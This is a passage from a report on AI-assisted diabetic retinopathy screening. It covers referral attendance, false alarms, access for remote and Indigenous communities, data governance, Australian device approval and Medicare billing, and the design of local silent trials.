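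Better evidence comes from NYC-SIGHT, a glaucoma screening trial in New York cited in *From Algorithm to Care*. Researchers randomly assigned groups of participants to usual care or to patient navigation, which is personal help with getting to appointments. Attendance at the first eye examination was 51.8% with navigation and 38.1% without. This gain of about 14 percentage points is similar to the 12-point gain from immediate results in Rwanda. A service could offer both navigation and immediate results, although nobody has shown that the gains would add together.

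Distance seems to make a larger difference than either. In a glaucoma programme in Odisha, India, which did not use AI, 96.0% of people referred at the base hospital attended a further examination, compared with 58.2% of those referred from community screening. Location may not explain the whole gap, because people already at a hospital probably differ from those screened in the community. Still, the gap suggests that a hospital endocrinology clinic could get many more flagged patients examined if the eye department saw them the same day. In Israel, where the retina clinic was part of the same institution but the examination required a separate visit, fewer than half of patients are known to have attended.

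Remote clinics rarely have an eye department on site. They could arrange for an ophthalmologist to view flagged photographs over a video link while the patient is still there, or save non-urgent cases for a visiting specialist. They could also pay for transport and accommodation. These measures directly address distance and cost, but Leigh and colleagues do not list them among the extra forms of help in their six studies. The effect of these measures on attendance after AI screening is therefore still a matter of judgement.

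A same-day video consultation lets the ophthalmologist rule out some false positives before anyone travels and explain to the other patients why they need to make the trip. It would also shorten the wait for patients who need treatment soon, if an ophthalmologist is available when the camera is in use.

### False alarms when the specialist is far away

A false positive takes up a specialist appointment that another patient may be waiting for. In a city, the patient also loses a few hours. A patient from a remote community may spend days away from work and family, with a flight or a long drive and paid accommodation. After making such a journey unnecessarily, the patient may be less willing to travel after another positive result, even though that result could be correct.

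As in Midland, false alarms can greatly outnumber true cases. *Accuracy of portable artificial intelligence-supported fundus camera* describes a primary care test of a portable camera with EyerMaps software. Among 126 people whose photographs a retina specialist could grade, 17 had disease that needed referral. The software flagged all 17, but it also flagged 46 of the other 109. If everyone it flagged had gone to a specialist, nearly three in four would have made an unnecessary trip. Efforts to raise attendance would also have led to more of these trips.

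A hypothetical remote clinic has 200 diabetes patients, 10% of them with referable DR, and uses software that performs as it did for Joseph and colleagues. They also referred people with unreadable photographs. In their study, 13.4% of images were unreadable, and the calculation applies that rate to patients.

| Reason for referral | Patients |
|---|---|
| Photograph unreadable | 27 |
| Correct flag for referable DR | 14 |
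| False alarm | 6 |
| Total | 47 |

In this example, unreadable photographs cause more than four times as many journeys as false alarms. Some of the 27 patients with unreadable photographs would have retinopathy or a cataract that needs surgery, so not all of their journeys would be wasted. But if drops and a second attempt produced readable photographs for half of them, the clinic would save more journeys than by eliminating every false alarm. With less specific software, false alarms would cause a larger share of the journeys. At the 80.8% specificity measured for SELENA+ in the Pilbara, there would be about 30 false alarms instead of six.

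Kanagasingam and colleagues recommend having an ophthalmologist check flagged photographs first, but the ophthalmologist could wrongly overrule a correct flag. The retina specialists who graded single photographs for Chia and colleagues missed 13% of the eyes with more than mild disease. At that rate, about two of the 14 people correctly flagged in the example would go home with untreated disease. The remote clinic can reduce that risk by asking the ophthalmologist to overrule the software only when the flag has another clear explanation, such as drusen or a reflection, and to repeat the photograph when in doubt.

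Using AI to read OCT scans as a second stage of screening could also reduce unnecessary referrals for macular oedema, according to a study by Shuyi Zhang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and colleagues, reported by HealthDay (2026). The study included a randomised trial of 276 patients with suspected oedema. The approach was noninferior to standard practice, meaning that any loss of performance stayed within a preset limit. A remote clinic would need an OCT machine and someone to operate it, which may be worthwhile if the alternative is to fly people out for the same scan.

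Flagged patients with suspected proliferative disease or macular oedema fall under Australia's four-week limit, but those with moderate retinopathy could often wait for a visiting specialist instead of travelling straight away. The clinic needs to know the suspected severity to separate these groups. If the software gives only a yes-or-no result, a person would have to look at the photographs to decide who should travel first.

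## Who gets screened: access in remote and underserved communities

Fairness in screening can mean equal accuracy, equal access or equal outcome. Equal accuracy means the software has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group of patients. Equal access means the same share of each group has an eye check when it is due. Equal outcome means that, in each group, the same share of people with sight-threatening disease get treatment in time to keep their sight. A service can achieve one of these without the others, as this invented example shows. Each column starts with 100 people who have referable DR. The software detects 90% of the cases that are photographed, except in the right-hand column, where it detects 80%.

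| | City clinic | Remote, camera in a distant town | Remote, visiting van | Remote, van plus local treatment, weaker software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed | 80 | 40 | 80 | 90 |
| Flagged | 72 | 36 | 72 | 72 |
| Treated | 54 | 18 | 36 | 54 |

The camera in the distant town would pass an accuracy study, yet only a third as many people get treatment there as in the city. The van makes access equal, but half of the people flagged by its screening never reach treatment. When treatment is available locally and the van reaches more people, as many people get treatment as in the city, even with the weaker software.

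Even when two groups are treated at the same rate, one can have far more blindness. *Implementation of A New, Mobile Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Model Incorporating Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Drinkwater et al., 2025) cites an estimate that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are six times as likely as other Australians to develop referable DR. If 54% of affected people in each group were treated, about six times as many Indigenous people as other Australians would go untreated in populations of the same size.

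### The Pilbara van

Li and colleagues describe a service that tried to improve access in the Pilbara, where Lions Outback Vision, the outreach arm of Perth's Lions Eye Institute, is the only public provider of ophthalmology. A government programme had put retinal cameras in several local clinics in 2016, but staff used them to screen only 23 people in 2022. Li and colleagues blame staff turnover and the wait for readers elsewhere to assess the images. Lions Outback Vision's existing large van visited more than 20 towns but had no capacity for routine screening and could not use rough roads. The team therefore fitted out a smaller van with an automated table-mounted camera, a handheld spare and satellite internet.

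Before starting, the team consulted local Aboriginal communities and health organisations. Several of those organisations, including Puntukurnu Aboriginal Medical Service and Mawarnkarra Health Service, helped develop the ethical framework for evaluating the service. Community meetings also changed how the service ran. For example, the team encouraged patients to bring relatives, because it would have been inappropriate for a woman to be alone in the van with a male operator. An Aboriginal eye health coordinator taught the operator how to explain the AI.

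Staff searched their own records, and records shared by Aboriginal community-controlled services and the state's country health service, for people who were overdue for a check. They texted and telephoned these people before the van arrived. Elders and Facebook posts encouraged others to walk in. Patients could also get free reading glasses.

The operator, a research officer with no health qualification, recorded each patient's details, tested their sight on a letter chart and photographed both eyes. Some patients needed dilating drops, which they received after an eye pressure check. While they waited, they could watch a video about retinopathy in English or Martu Wangka, a local Aboriginal language. Two AI systems, RetCAD and SELENA+, each produced a report. The operator went through the result with the patient, agreed a follow-up plan and sent a copy to the patient's primary care provider.

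A remote clinician was available throughout to supervise, and held an immediate telehealth consultation if the patient had referable disease. This backup mattered because SELENA+ and RetCAD must sometimes have disagreed. *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* found that SELENA+ raised many more false alarms than RetCAD. Internet failures sometimes delayed the upload, and therefore the result.

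The van visited nine communities between 14 February and 20 August 2024. Seventy-eight patients agreed to take part in the research, of whom 44 (56.4%) were Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Of their 155 photographs, 16 (10.3%) showed referable DR and 13 (8.4%) were unreadable. Staff used the handheld spare camera for 111 of the photographs, including all 16 that showed referable DR. The main camera had broken down after a trip on rough roads, which may be why staff used the spare so much.

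The 10.3% figure understates how common referable disease was among people with diabetes. Twenty-four of the 78 patients were unsure whether they had diabetes, and none of them had retinopathy. Among the other 54 patients, about 15% of the photographs showed referable disease.

### An elevenfold rise from a low base

Li and colleagues report that the van screened 11 times as many people as the Pilbara's clinic cameras had in the same months of 2023. They give neither count, and the 2023 data are unpublished. If the van screened only the 78 people who joined the research, the clinics had screened about seven. Both totals would be somewhat higher if the van also screened patients who declined to join.

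The baseline covers only the clinic cameras and leaves out anyone who saw an optometrist or ophthalmologist in 2023, so total screening in the region may not have risen elevenfold. Some of the van's patients might otherwise have had their eyes checked elsewhere. The paper also doesn't give the number of people with diabetes in the nine communities, so readers can't work out what share of them the van reached.

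The comparison with the 2023 clinics measures the combined effect of the van, cameras, dedicated operator, reminder calls, free glasses and AI, all of which were new. According to WA Health's *Chronic disease care on country*, Lions Outback Vision launched the van in August 2023, near the end of the baseline period.

Most of the rise in screening probably came from the van and the outreach. A person counts as screened whether software or a doctor reads the photograph, and the 78 research patients amount to only about three a week, so the on-call clinician could easily have read their photographs. The AI may have attracted some people who wanted an immediate answer, and it made the operator less dependent on the clinician. Its larger benefit was probably in follow-up, since patients who hear their results immediately are more likely to attend a referral.

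Outreach in remote Queensland greatly increased screening without AI. In *An Innovative Australian Outreach Model of Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Remote Communities*, Glasson, Crossland and Larkins (2015) studied a diabetes team that added a retinal camera to its existing visits and sent the photographs to a distant general practitioner. Among 141 patients in 11 communities, the share with appropriate screening rose from 16.3% to 66.3%. The service had photographed all of these patients, so the rise across everyone with diabetes in those communities was probably smaller.

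Later accounts of the Pilbara service report a larger increase. An April 2026 article in Medicus, the Australian Medical Association's journal in Western Australia, reports a 17-fold rise in screening, as does the Lions Eye Institute's *AI-powered retinal screening tool draws state and national media attention*. Neither gives the underlying counts. The figure may cover the full 12 months of the Pilbara Challenge, a state innovation competition whose A$5 million prize Lions Outback Vision won in 2024.

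Lions Outback Vision is now moving the technology into permanent clinics through a spin-off called Ninox Vision. Broome Regional Aboriginal Medical Service and Ord Valley Aboriginal Health Service had access by April 2026. These clinics will be a better test of the new cameras and AI than the van was, because their older cameras were also in places that patients already visited. Medicare payments alone have done little to get patients screened at such clinics. Rural Health West, which supports the rural health workforce in Western Australia, reports only about 8,000 claims for retinal photography in general practice in more than nine years, most of them in that state.

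### The Indian Health Service and its human readers

The Indian Health Service (IHS), the US federal agency responsible for health care for American Indians and Alaska Natives, began bringing retinal cameras into primary care in 2000. Human readers continued to assess the images, so the results show how much a service can gain by moving cameras into primary care without using AI. Fonda, Bursell and colleagues described the programme in a 2020 paper, *The Indian Health Service Primary Care-Based Teleophthalmology Program for Diabetic Eye Disease*.

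Staff photograph patients with diabetes when they come for an ordinary appointment and send the images to a national reading centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Optometrists there grade the images under an ophthalmologist's supervision and send a report to the patient's primary care provider. The staff member taking the photographs can ask for an urgent reading if something looks seriously wrong. The centre had four readers when Fonda and colleagues wrote, and the programme photographed 29,958 patients in the 2019 financial year. That is about 30 patients per reader each working day.

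The clearest evidence of better access comes from the first site, Phoenix Indian Medical Center, where the share of patients with diabetes who had a yearly eye examination rose from 50% in 1999 to 75% in 2003. At a nearby clinic without the programme, it stayed between 51% and 59%. Laser treatment for retinopathy rose by 51% at the medical centre over the same period, which suggests that more patients were treated as well as screened. Fonda and colleagues give no treatment figures for the other clinic, so part of that increase could have had another cause.

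Across the whole IHS, the yearly examination rate, which counts both photographs and ordinary eye examinations, rose from 49.0% in 2007 to 61.3% in 2015. Fonda and colleagues attribute much of the rise to the programme because the capacity for ordinary examinations had barely changed. They could not test this statistically, and several of them had worked for the programme or its contractor.

By 2019 the programme had 99 sites in 23 states, but over three years it had reached only about a quarter of IHS patients with diabetes. Clinics had joined more slowly than the organisers expected, even though the programme paid for equipment, training, image reading and technical support, and a clinic had to provide only a room and the operator's salary. Fonda and colleagues suspect that habit, professional resistance, disruption to the clinic's routine, and competition for staff and space kept clinics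 from joining sooner.

AI would not remove these obstacles, since someone still has to photograph the patient. *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care* (Steinzor and Armstrong, 2026) reports that in underserved American clinics, many AI tools are expensive and hard to introduce, and overworked staff often lack the time to take the photographs.

Bringing patients back is also difficult. Bursell, Fonda and colleagues (2026), in *Rates of nonproliferative diabetic retinopathy (NPDR) regression among patients*, followed 5,735 people in whom the programme had found early retinopathy. Of these, 46.8% had no further examination in the programme between six months and three years later. Some may have seen an eye doctor elsewhere, but being screened once does not necessarily mean having regular access to screening.

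Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetic Retinopathy on the Decline Among Native Americans* reports that retinopathy became less common as the IHS expanded its diabetes programmes, and that researchers partly credit the eye programme. Better control of blood glucose prevents retinopathy and photographs do not, so the decline is stronger evidence for better diabetes care than for screening. A fall in vision loss would be more direct evidence that screening works.

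The Indian Health Service (IHS) does not appear to have replaced its human readers with AI. According to its *General Information* page, eye doctors interpret the photographs. Its *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, which cites a 2025 government memorandum, describes the agency's AI use as limited and non-clinical, for tasks such as drafting documents and scheduling. In 2020, Fonda and colleagues planned to use AI only to identify patients with little or no retinopathy, so that readers could look at the more serious cases first. Neither IHS page mentions this kind of triage.

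The Indian Health Service's *Increasing Access to Eye Care* reports that over 80 clinics participate and that only half of patients with diabetes get a yearly examination. That rate is lower than the 61.3% recorded in 2015, but the page is undated and may repeat an old figure, so it is weak evidence of a decline.

### Johns Hopkins before and after AI

Johns Hopkins Medicine, a mostly urban US health system, began installing IDx-DR at some of its primary care sites in 2020. In a study published in 2024, its researchers compared the share of patients with diabetes who had an eye test in 2019 with the share in 2021. The records covered more than 17,000 patients each year.

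| Sites | Tested in 2019 | Tested in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed AI between the two years | 46.1% | 54.5% |
| Never had AI | 40.4% | 40.3% |

The researchers weighted the records to make the groups more alike in age, race, insurance, income and other characteristics. They then estimated that the testing rate rose 7.6 percentage points more at the AI sites (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1). In a clinic with 1,000 diabetes patients, that would mean 76 more people tested in a year.

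The gains at the AI sites differed greatly between groups:

| Patients at AI sites | Change in share tested, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | +19.0 |
| Medicaid insurance | +13.7 |
| Black or African American | +12.2 |
| Not English-speaking | +2.8 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | +2.3 |
| Asian | +0.4 |

Testing among Black patients fell by 0.6 points at the sites without AI, so the rise at the AI sites was not part of a general trend. The gap between Asian and Black patients at the AI sites shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5. But American Indian and Alaska Native patients gained little, so the benefit did not extend to every disadvantaged group.

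The health system did not assign AI to sites at random. Patients at the AI sites had lower incomes on average, and a larger share of them were already having eye tests in 2019. Weighting can correct for differences like income, but not for unrecorded ones, such as how keen a site's manager was to improve screening. The pandemic also fell between the two years, and some sites may have recovered faster than others.

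The study counted the AI photograph as an eye test, so putting a camera in the clinic was likely to raise the testing rate. A camera with human readers might have raised it too. The results are good evidence that convenience matters, but not of how much the AI added. They are also weak evidence about remote communities, because nearly all the patients lived in cities. Michael Abràmoff, a director of the software's manufacturer, was an author of both this study and the ACCESS trial.

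### Screening at home in Punjab

A study in Mohali district, in the Indian state of Punjab, helps to separate the effect of AI from that of location (Chauhan, Vale and colleagues, 2025, *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models*). Field workers went from house to house in 30 villages to find people aged 30 and over with diabetes. They offered each person one of three services, depending on where the person lived, until each service had enrolled 200 people.

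| Service offered | Eligible | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs at a local health centre, read by people | 335 | 135 (40%) |
| Photographs at home or nearby, read by AI | 231 | 31 (13%) |
| Standard care: counselling and referral to the district hospital, no photographs | 229 | 29 (13%) |

Refusal rates were the same in the AI group and the standard care group, which had no AI, so AI probably wasn't what persuaded people to take part. Distance was the most common reason for declining an invitation to the health centre. Bringing the service closer most likely increased participation, regardless of who or what read the photographs. The comparison is imperfect because counselling requires less of people than an eye check, and the three groups came from different villages.

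The paper gives the number who refused the health centre as both 135 and 140, and in places it describes everyone aged 30 and over as having diabetes. The first error is too small to explain the gap between 40% and 13%, and the second does not affect the refusal rates.

Home screening took longer. The team could screen 12 people a day at the health centre but only eight a day in the community, where staff had to move the equipment. For every 100 eligible people, the health centre would reach 60 in five days, and the community service would reach 87 in about 11 days. Participants also waited up to seven days for their AI reports, even though the software worked offline and could give a result during the visit, which is one of the main advantages of AI.

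### People who do not come to the clinic

Clinics that screen patients during other appointments miss anyone who has no appointment. Scheetz and colleagues invited only people already attending their five Australian clinics, and the IHS programme works the same way. Suppose a community has 1,000 people with diabetes, 700 of them visit the clinic in a year, and staff photograph 80% of those visitors. The clinic's records would show 80% coverage, but only 56% of the community's people with diabetes would have been photographed.

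The other 300 may include people with poorly controlled diabetes, no transport or little trust in the health service. Their retinopathy could be more advanced than in people who attend regularly, but no accuracy study in a clinic can measure this. The figure of 1,000 also leaves out people with undiagnosed diabetes.

Reminder calls reach only people a service has on record and can contact. The Punjab team found people in their homes, but that took 39 days in the health centre's area alone. A remote clinic could instead combine its diabetes register with hospital and pharmacy records, if the community agrees, and ask local health workers to visit people who are overdue for screening. To find out whether access has improved, the clinic should divide the number of people screened by the number known to have diabetes in the community, and report results for Indigenous and non-Indigenous patients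 separately.

Access to treatment has to improve as well. WA Health describes specialists flying into the Pilbara with a lightweight head-mounted laser so that patients can be treated in their own communities. Many remote patients would otherwise have to travel to a regional centre, which delays treatment. Finding more disease may do little to narrow the gap in outcomes if patients still have to make this journey.

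### Four cameras for 27 First Nations

In June 2026, Keewaytinook Okimakanak eHealth, a First Nations health technology service in northern Ontario, launched AI-assisted screening for the 27 First Nations it serves. Ekman (2026), in *Retinal cameras to rotate among 27 communities for crucial eye screenings*, reports that four portable cameras will rotate among the communities. A trained community member will take the photographs, and patients can have follow-up care by video or telephone. The organisers expect the service to save patients travel, physicians time and the health system money, but no results were available at launch.

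Each camera has to cover about seven communities. To visit them all each year, it can spend less than eight weeks on each, including travel time. People who are away or unwell during that time may have to wait until the next round. A local operator could keep a list of those people and help them arrange a check elsewhere.

Mobile eye screening for First Nations in Canada began long before AI screening. *Teleophthalmology for First Nations Clients at Risk of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a project, led by the Inter Tribal Health Authority in British Columbia, that started in 2008 and became a permanent programme in 2011. Staff telephoned patients and brought a screening clinic to their communities by truck, which increased the number of people screened, according to *Eye care delivery models to improve access to eye care*, a review of services for Indigenous peoples in wealthy countries.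 The review also includes an older mobile diabetes clinic in the same province, which visited Indigenous communities once a year and cost less than the existing alternative. Showing what AI adds to the Ontario service would require comparing the service with programmes like these, as well as with no local screening.

### Who decides, and who holds the images

Indigenous organisations' control over these services varies. A First Nations organisation runs the programme in northern Ontario, while in the Pilbara, Aboriginal organisations helped to shape the service but Lions Outback Vision ran it. Li and colleagues think that equipping Aboriginal community-controlled services to do their own screening would give them more power than relying on visiting services. In the United States, tribes operate 476 of the 568 outpatient facilities in the Indian Health Service (IHS) system, and each can decide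 whether to join the eye programme.

*Co-Defining Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Priorities for First Nations People* (Lovo, 2026) describes a meeting of about 70 people in Winnipeg, Manitoba, on AI in health care for First Nations people with disabilities and older people. It concludes that AI must be "led under First Nations authority" and support human care relationships instead of replacing them. Participants also raised privacy, bias, and each Nation's right to set its own rules for data. They did not discuss retinal screening specifically, but all of these concerns apply to it.

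Several Indigenous organisations have set out general principles for data. The First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada uses OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance uses CARE, which stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under both sets of principles, data concerns the whole community as well as the individual patient.

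Possession matters in practice because retinal photographs often leave the clinic. In the Pilbara, they went to an online platform run by the camera's manufacturer. The later Ninox Vision service sends photographs to the cloud, where a version of Google's ARDA analyses them. Medicus reports that Google handed the software over to Ninox Vision and has no further connection to the service. That addresses one concern about who can see the photographs, but a community still needs to know where they are stored, who can reuse them and whether it can have them deleted.

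The IHS keeps its images on its own server in Phoenix. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) states that the programme does not use the cloud or store data with contractors. The programme keeps the records for 75 years after a patient's last episode of care or death. This arrangement limits commercial access, but it does not by itself give tribes control over the images, because a federal agency holds them.

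The IHS leaves consent for photography to each clinic and compares the procedure to an X-ray. Patients who do not want to provide the necessary information can have an eye examination with dilating drops instead. In the Pilbara, the operator told patients that AI would analyse their photographs and asked separately for permission to use their data in research. Those who refused this permission could still be screened.

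Of the 50 Pilbara patients who completed a survey, 48 were happy with the use of AI and two were unsure. All of them had chosen to come to the van, so the survey did not include people who stayed away. Li and colleagues cite a New Zealand study in which 64% of Pacific Islanders and 39% of Māori participants preferred screening led by people, even if it meant a longer wait, compared with 28% of participants of European ancestry. Offering only AI could put some patients off, so services should also offer a human reading.

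Lions Outback Vision plans to study whether AI can detect heart disease from retinal images. Patients who agreed to an eye check have not necessarily agreed to this use of their photographs, and a finding about heart disease in a small community could affect people who were never photographed. Removing names protects individual patients, but it does not stop researchers from drawing conclusions about the community. A written agreement made before screening starts could require the community's approval for each new use of the photographs, including training commercial software.

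## Running the service: staff, equipment, approval and local testing

Once a community or hospital has agreed to AI screening, the clinic needs a trained operator, a camera that can send photographs to the software, a room that staff can darken, and appointments long enough for dilating drops and a second attempt at the photographs. Someone has to explain the result to the patient, and a named clinician has to make sure each result leads to the right follow-up.

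### Before the first patient

The Aboriginal Health Council of South Australia's *Deadly Sights Communicare and MBS Guide* (2019) describes the work for services whose own staff read the photographs. A trained operator tests the patient's sight, takes the photographs and uploads them to the patient's record. The upload creates a reminder for a trained assessor, who reads the photographs, then refers the patient or books next year's check. If the assessor works through the list only once a month, patients can wait weeks for an answer. AI can remove that wait, but staff still have to test sight, take and upload the photographs, and arrange referrals and yearly checks.

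AHCSA recommends naming each image file with the patient's name, the date and which eye it shows, so that nobody adds a photograph to the wrong record. Some services had trouble uploading images. Files under about 1.5 megabytes lack the detail an assessor needs, and files over about 2 megabytes can slow the records system.

The camera also has to work with the chosen software. In the Pilbara, RetCAD and SELENA+ ran inside the camera manufacturer's online platform and gave results during the visit. ARDA had no available connection to that platform, so the researchers ran it on batches of photographs afterwards. Without that connection, a system cannot give patients a same-day result. Before signing a contract, a clinic should follow a test photograph from the camera to the patient's record.

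General practices are less prepared for screening. Watson, McCluskey and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers and facilitators to diabetic retinopathy screening within Australian primary care*, interviewed 15 general practitioners (GPs), none of whom had a retinal camera. One had tried screening and given up because the images were poor and hard to interpret. Almost all liked the idea of AI, but 10 mentioned lack of time, and 11 said a particular staff member would have to take charge of screening. Cameras are less of an obstacle for Aboriginal health services because the federal government paid for cameras and training between 2017 and 2021, according to the Brien Holden Foundation's *PEHET Retinal Camera Toolkit* (2021).

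A clinic should train at least two operators, since one resignation could otherwise stop the service. In Scheetz and colleagues' study, training averaged only three hours plus four supervised sessions.

### Device approval

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medical devices in Australia. According to the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ordinary device rules cover any AI that meets the definition of a medical device, as software that screens for retinopathy does. Duffy's *Regulation of Software and AI* (2024) explains that suppliers need an entry in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods, and that the TGA accepts supporting evidence from comparable overseas regulators. A product can therefore be registered without being tested on Australian patients.

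The TGA requires manufacturers to describe their training and test data and to justify the amount statistically. Its *AI/ML in medical devices* (2024) lists common problems, including test sets that are too small or unrelated to the intended patients.

The rules have changed little. *TGA publishes consultation findings* (Gordon, Wolbers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the TGA's review found them broadly suitable for AI, with some targeted reforms needed. The TGA issued new guidance in February 2026, which Mallesons describes in *New TGA guidance on the regulation of AI-based software medical devices* (2026). *Healthcare software* (Williams, Teague and colleagues, 2026) reports that the TGA has also made medical software an enforcement priority for 2026 and 2027.

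Approval shows that the manufacturer has supplied evidence of safety and performance for a stated purpose, but not how accurate the software will be with a given clinic's patients and camera, or how many photographs it will reject. In one comparison that Retinal Physician summarises, seven algorithms read 311,604 photographs of US veterans, with sensitivities ranging from 51% to 86%. Evidence about daily use is also limited. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* found little on workflow or monitoring for any of the 13 systems certified in the EU.

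The software's approved purpose may exclude people with known retinopathy or cameras the manufacturer has not tested. A clinic that uses the software outside that purpose has less evidence to rely on. Allens' *Same rules, smarter tools* (2026) explains that suppliers must keep monitoring a product after they sell it, including uses outside its approved purpose.

### Approved software and tested software in the Pilbara

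When the Pilbara researchers published *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* in December 2025, RetCAD and SELENA+ had Australian approval, but nobody had validated them specifically in First Nations people. ARDA had undergone that validation in Perth and had a European CE mark, but nobody had applied for Australian approval.

The study partly filled the gap in evidence for RetCAD, which had sensitivity and specificity of about 97% each in a group that was 70% First Nations. SELENA+ had the same approval but produced about six times as many false alarms.

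ARDA's current regulatory status is unclear. Ninox Vision, the spin-off that now runs a version of it, had given two Aboriginal health services access by April 2026. To supply them, the company would normally need a register entry or an exemption, such as the one for clinical trials. A clinic considering the service should ask Ninox Vision for the entry number, look it up in the public register and check that the entry covers the current version and the clinic's camera. It should also ask how that version differs from the one tested in Perth.

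### What Medicare pays for

Medicare has two items for retinal photography outside eye care, 12325 for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients and 12326 for everyone else. The Australian Government's *Health Insurance (General Medical Services Table) Regulations 2021* (2021) sets the conditions, and the fee was A$52 in July 2024. The Queensland Aboriginal and Islander Health Council's *MBS Quick Reference Guide for the ACCHO Sector* (2026) still listed both items in July 2026.

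The doctor who manages the patient's diabetes makes the claim, at most once a year for Indigenous patients and once every two years for others. The patient must have no known retinopathy and vision of at least 6/12 in each eye, and the eyes must differ by no more than two lines on the letter chart. These conditions exclude many long-standing patients of endocrinology clinics. A service with 200 eligible Indigenous patients could claim at most A$10,400 a year towards the operator, the camera and the software.

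The fee includes "analysis and reporting of the images", and the regulations do not mention AI. They stem from advice that the Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC) gave in 2014, four years before the FDA first authorised an autonomous system. The Health Department lets trained staff do any part of the work, as Carter reported for Optometry Australia, but the doctor "retains overall responsibility for claiming of the service". A doctor who looks at the photographs, considers the software's result and signs the report should therefore meet the conditions.

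It is less clear whether a doctor can claim for a software report that nobody has checked, because the department's note refers to trained or qualified "personnel". The United States has a separate billing code for "autonomous analysis and report", 92229, which the insurer Anthem lists in its guideline. An Australian clinic that plans to work without a human reader should get a written answer from Medicare before relying on the income.

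Few doctors claim the Medicare items for retinal photography. Watson and colleagues cite a forecast that the items would lead to screening for more than 400,000 people, but by July 2020 the total was 8,032. (Rural Health West's figure of about 8,000 claims over nine years seems to cover only one of the two items.) In 2022–23, an estimated 802 First Nations people had retinal photography under Medicare, according to AIHW's *The number and proportion of First Nations people screened for diabetic retinopathy*. Some services may photograph patients without claiming, but the government's free cameras did not lead to screening on a large scale.

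### Liability for a missed case

Neither approval nor the Medicare rules determine who is liable if the software misses disease and the patient loses vision. The department's note gives the doctor "overall responsibility", but this concerns billing. There appears to be no Australian court ruling or official guidance on retinal AI, so general law would apply. A patient could claim that the clinic or doctor was negligent, or that the manufacturer supplied a defective product. The outcome would probably depend on details such as whether the clinic had used the software for its approved purpose and whether staff had overlooked an obviously poor photograph.

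An Australian clinic can reduce the uncertainty in advance by asking its supplier to accept liability for the software's readings by contract, as the maker of IDx-DR does. It should also ask its insurer whether the policy covers results that no clinician has read. Staff should keep each photograph with its result and the software version, and tell patients that a clear result does not replace a full eye examination.

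### Running a silent trial

The clinic can test a system locally by running a silent trial before anyone relies on the results. Staff photograph patients as they will in routine use, with the same camera, room and policy on dilating drops, but act only on a human reading. Two trained graders who cannot see the software's output read every photograph, and a third settles disagreements. Examining everyone with unreadable photographs, and a random sample of the people cleared, would reveal disease that the graders could not see in the photographs.

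Before starting, the clinic should write down how it defines referable disease, how it will count unreadable photographs, and what result would make it reject the system.

A clinic should insist on a contract that gives it the software's unedited output for every photograph, including failures. In the Montreal trial, the manufacturer's grader checked the output first, so Antaki and colleagues could not separate the software's performance from the grader's. They also had no control over the software and learned little about why it failed on some images.

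### How many cases a local test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many people with referable disease take part, and healthy participants add nothing to it. An approximate formula gives the number of cases needed:

cases needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

The margin is the uncertainty on either side of the estimate, at 95% confidence. For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 35 cases. The Pilbara researchers used these assumptions and expected one photograph in five to show referable disease, so they needed 173 photographs. They got 39 referable photographs, though from only 23 people.

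| Referable cases | Margin at 90% sensitivity | Patients to screen if 10% have referable DR | Patients to screen if 2% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±11 points | 300 | 1,500 |
| 60 | ±8 points | 600 | 3,000 |
| 140 | ±5 points | 1,400 | 7,000 |

Thirty cases therefore leave sensitivity uncertain by roughly ten points either way. If the software found 27 of the 30, a more exact method would give a range of about 74% to 97% for its true sensitivity. Specificity can be estimated much more precisely, because the same 300 patients would include 270 without referable disease, enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within four points.

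A test with 30 cases can still catch a bad system. If the clinic rejects any software that misses seven or more of them, software with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail less than 3% of the time, while software with a true sensitivity of 70% would fail about 84% of the time. The test could not distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 85%.

The clinic should also report results separately for each camera and patient group. In Scheetz and colleagues' study, most of the excess false alarms at the Aboriginal service came from one site with its own camera, which could not be seen from the overall specificity. Splitting 30 cases between two cameras widens the margin of error for each to about 15 percentage points, so a difference in sensitivity between them will rarely be clear. False alarms and rejected photographs are more common, so they will usually reveal a problem sooner. Small clinics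 with the same camera and software can pool their cases.

### After a software or camera change

A new version of the software can perform very differently from the previous one. The Pilbara paper cites sensitivities of 84% to 86% for RetCAD version 1 and 95% to 97% for version 2, though these come from different studies. None of those studies tested version 2.2.0, which the Pilbara service used.

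Some updates can now reach clinics faster. The Medical Republic's *TGA giving AI updates a longer leash* describes guidance that lets manufacturers agree with the regulator in advance on a plan for changes, such as making the software compatible with more models of equipment. Manufacturers still have to test each change, but not at every clinic.

The clinic can check a software update by keeping the photographs from its silent trial and running them through the new version. Staff then need to look only at the photographs whose results have changed. Old photographs can't be used to test a new camera, so staff should photograph some patients with both cameras on the same day and compare the results.

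Between changes, the clinic can track the share of patients flagged, the share of photographs rejected and the share of flags that a specialist confirms. A sudden shift in any of them is a reason to investigate. None of these figures would reveal missed disease, so a human grader should also keep reading a random sample of the photographs that the software clears.

### Before and after AI in Navarre

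The University Hospital of Navarre, in Spain, has published an unusually long record of a screening service before and after it introduced AI. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) compares 19,828 patients screened before July 2020 with 22,962 screened afterwards. Nurses photographed people with type 2 diabetes every year, and four trained GPs read the photographs remotely. An ophthalmologist reviewed the cases the GPs referred and decided who needed an examination in person. After July 2020, the GPs saw the software's recommendation before they looked at the photographs.

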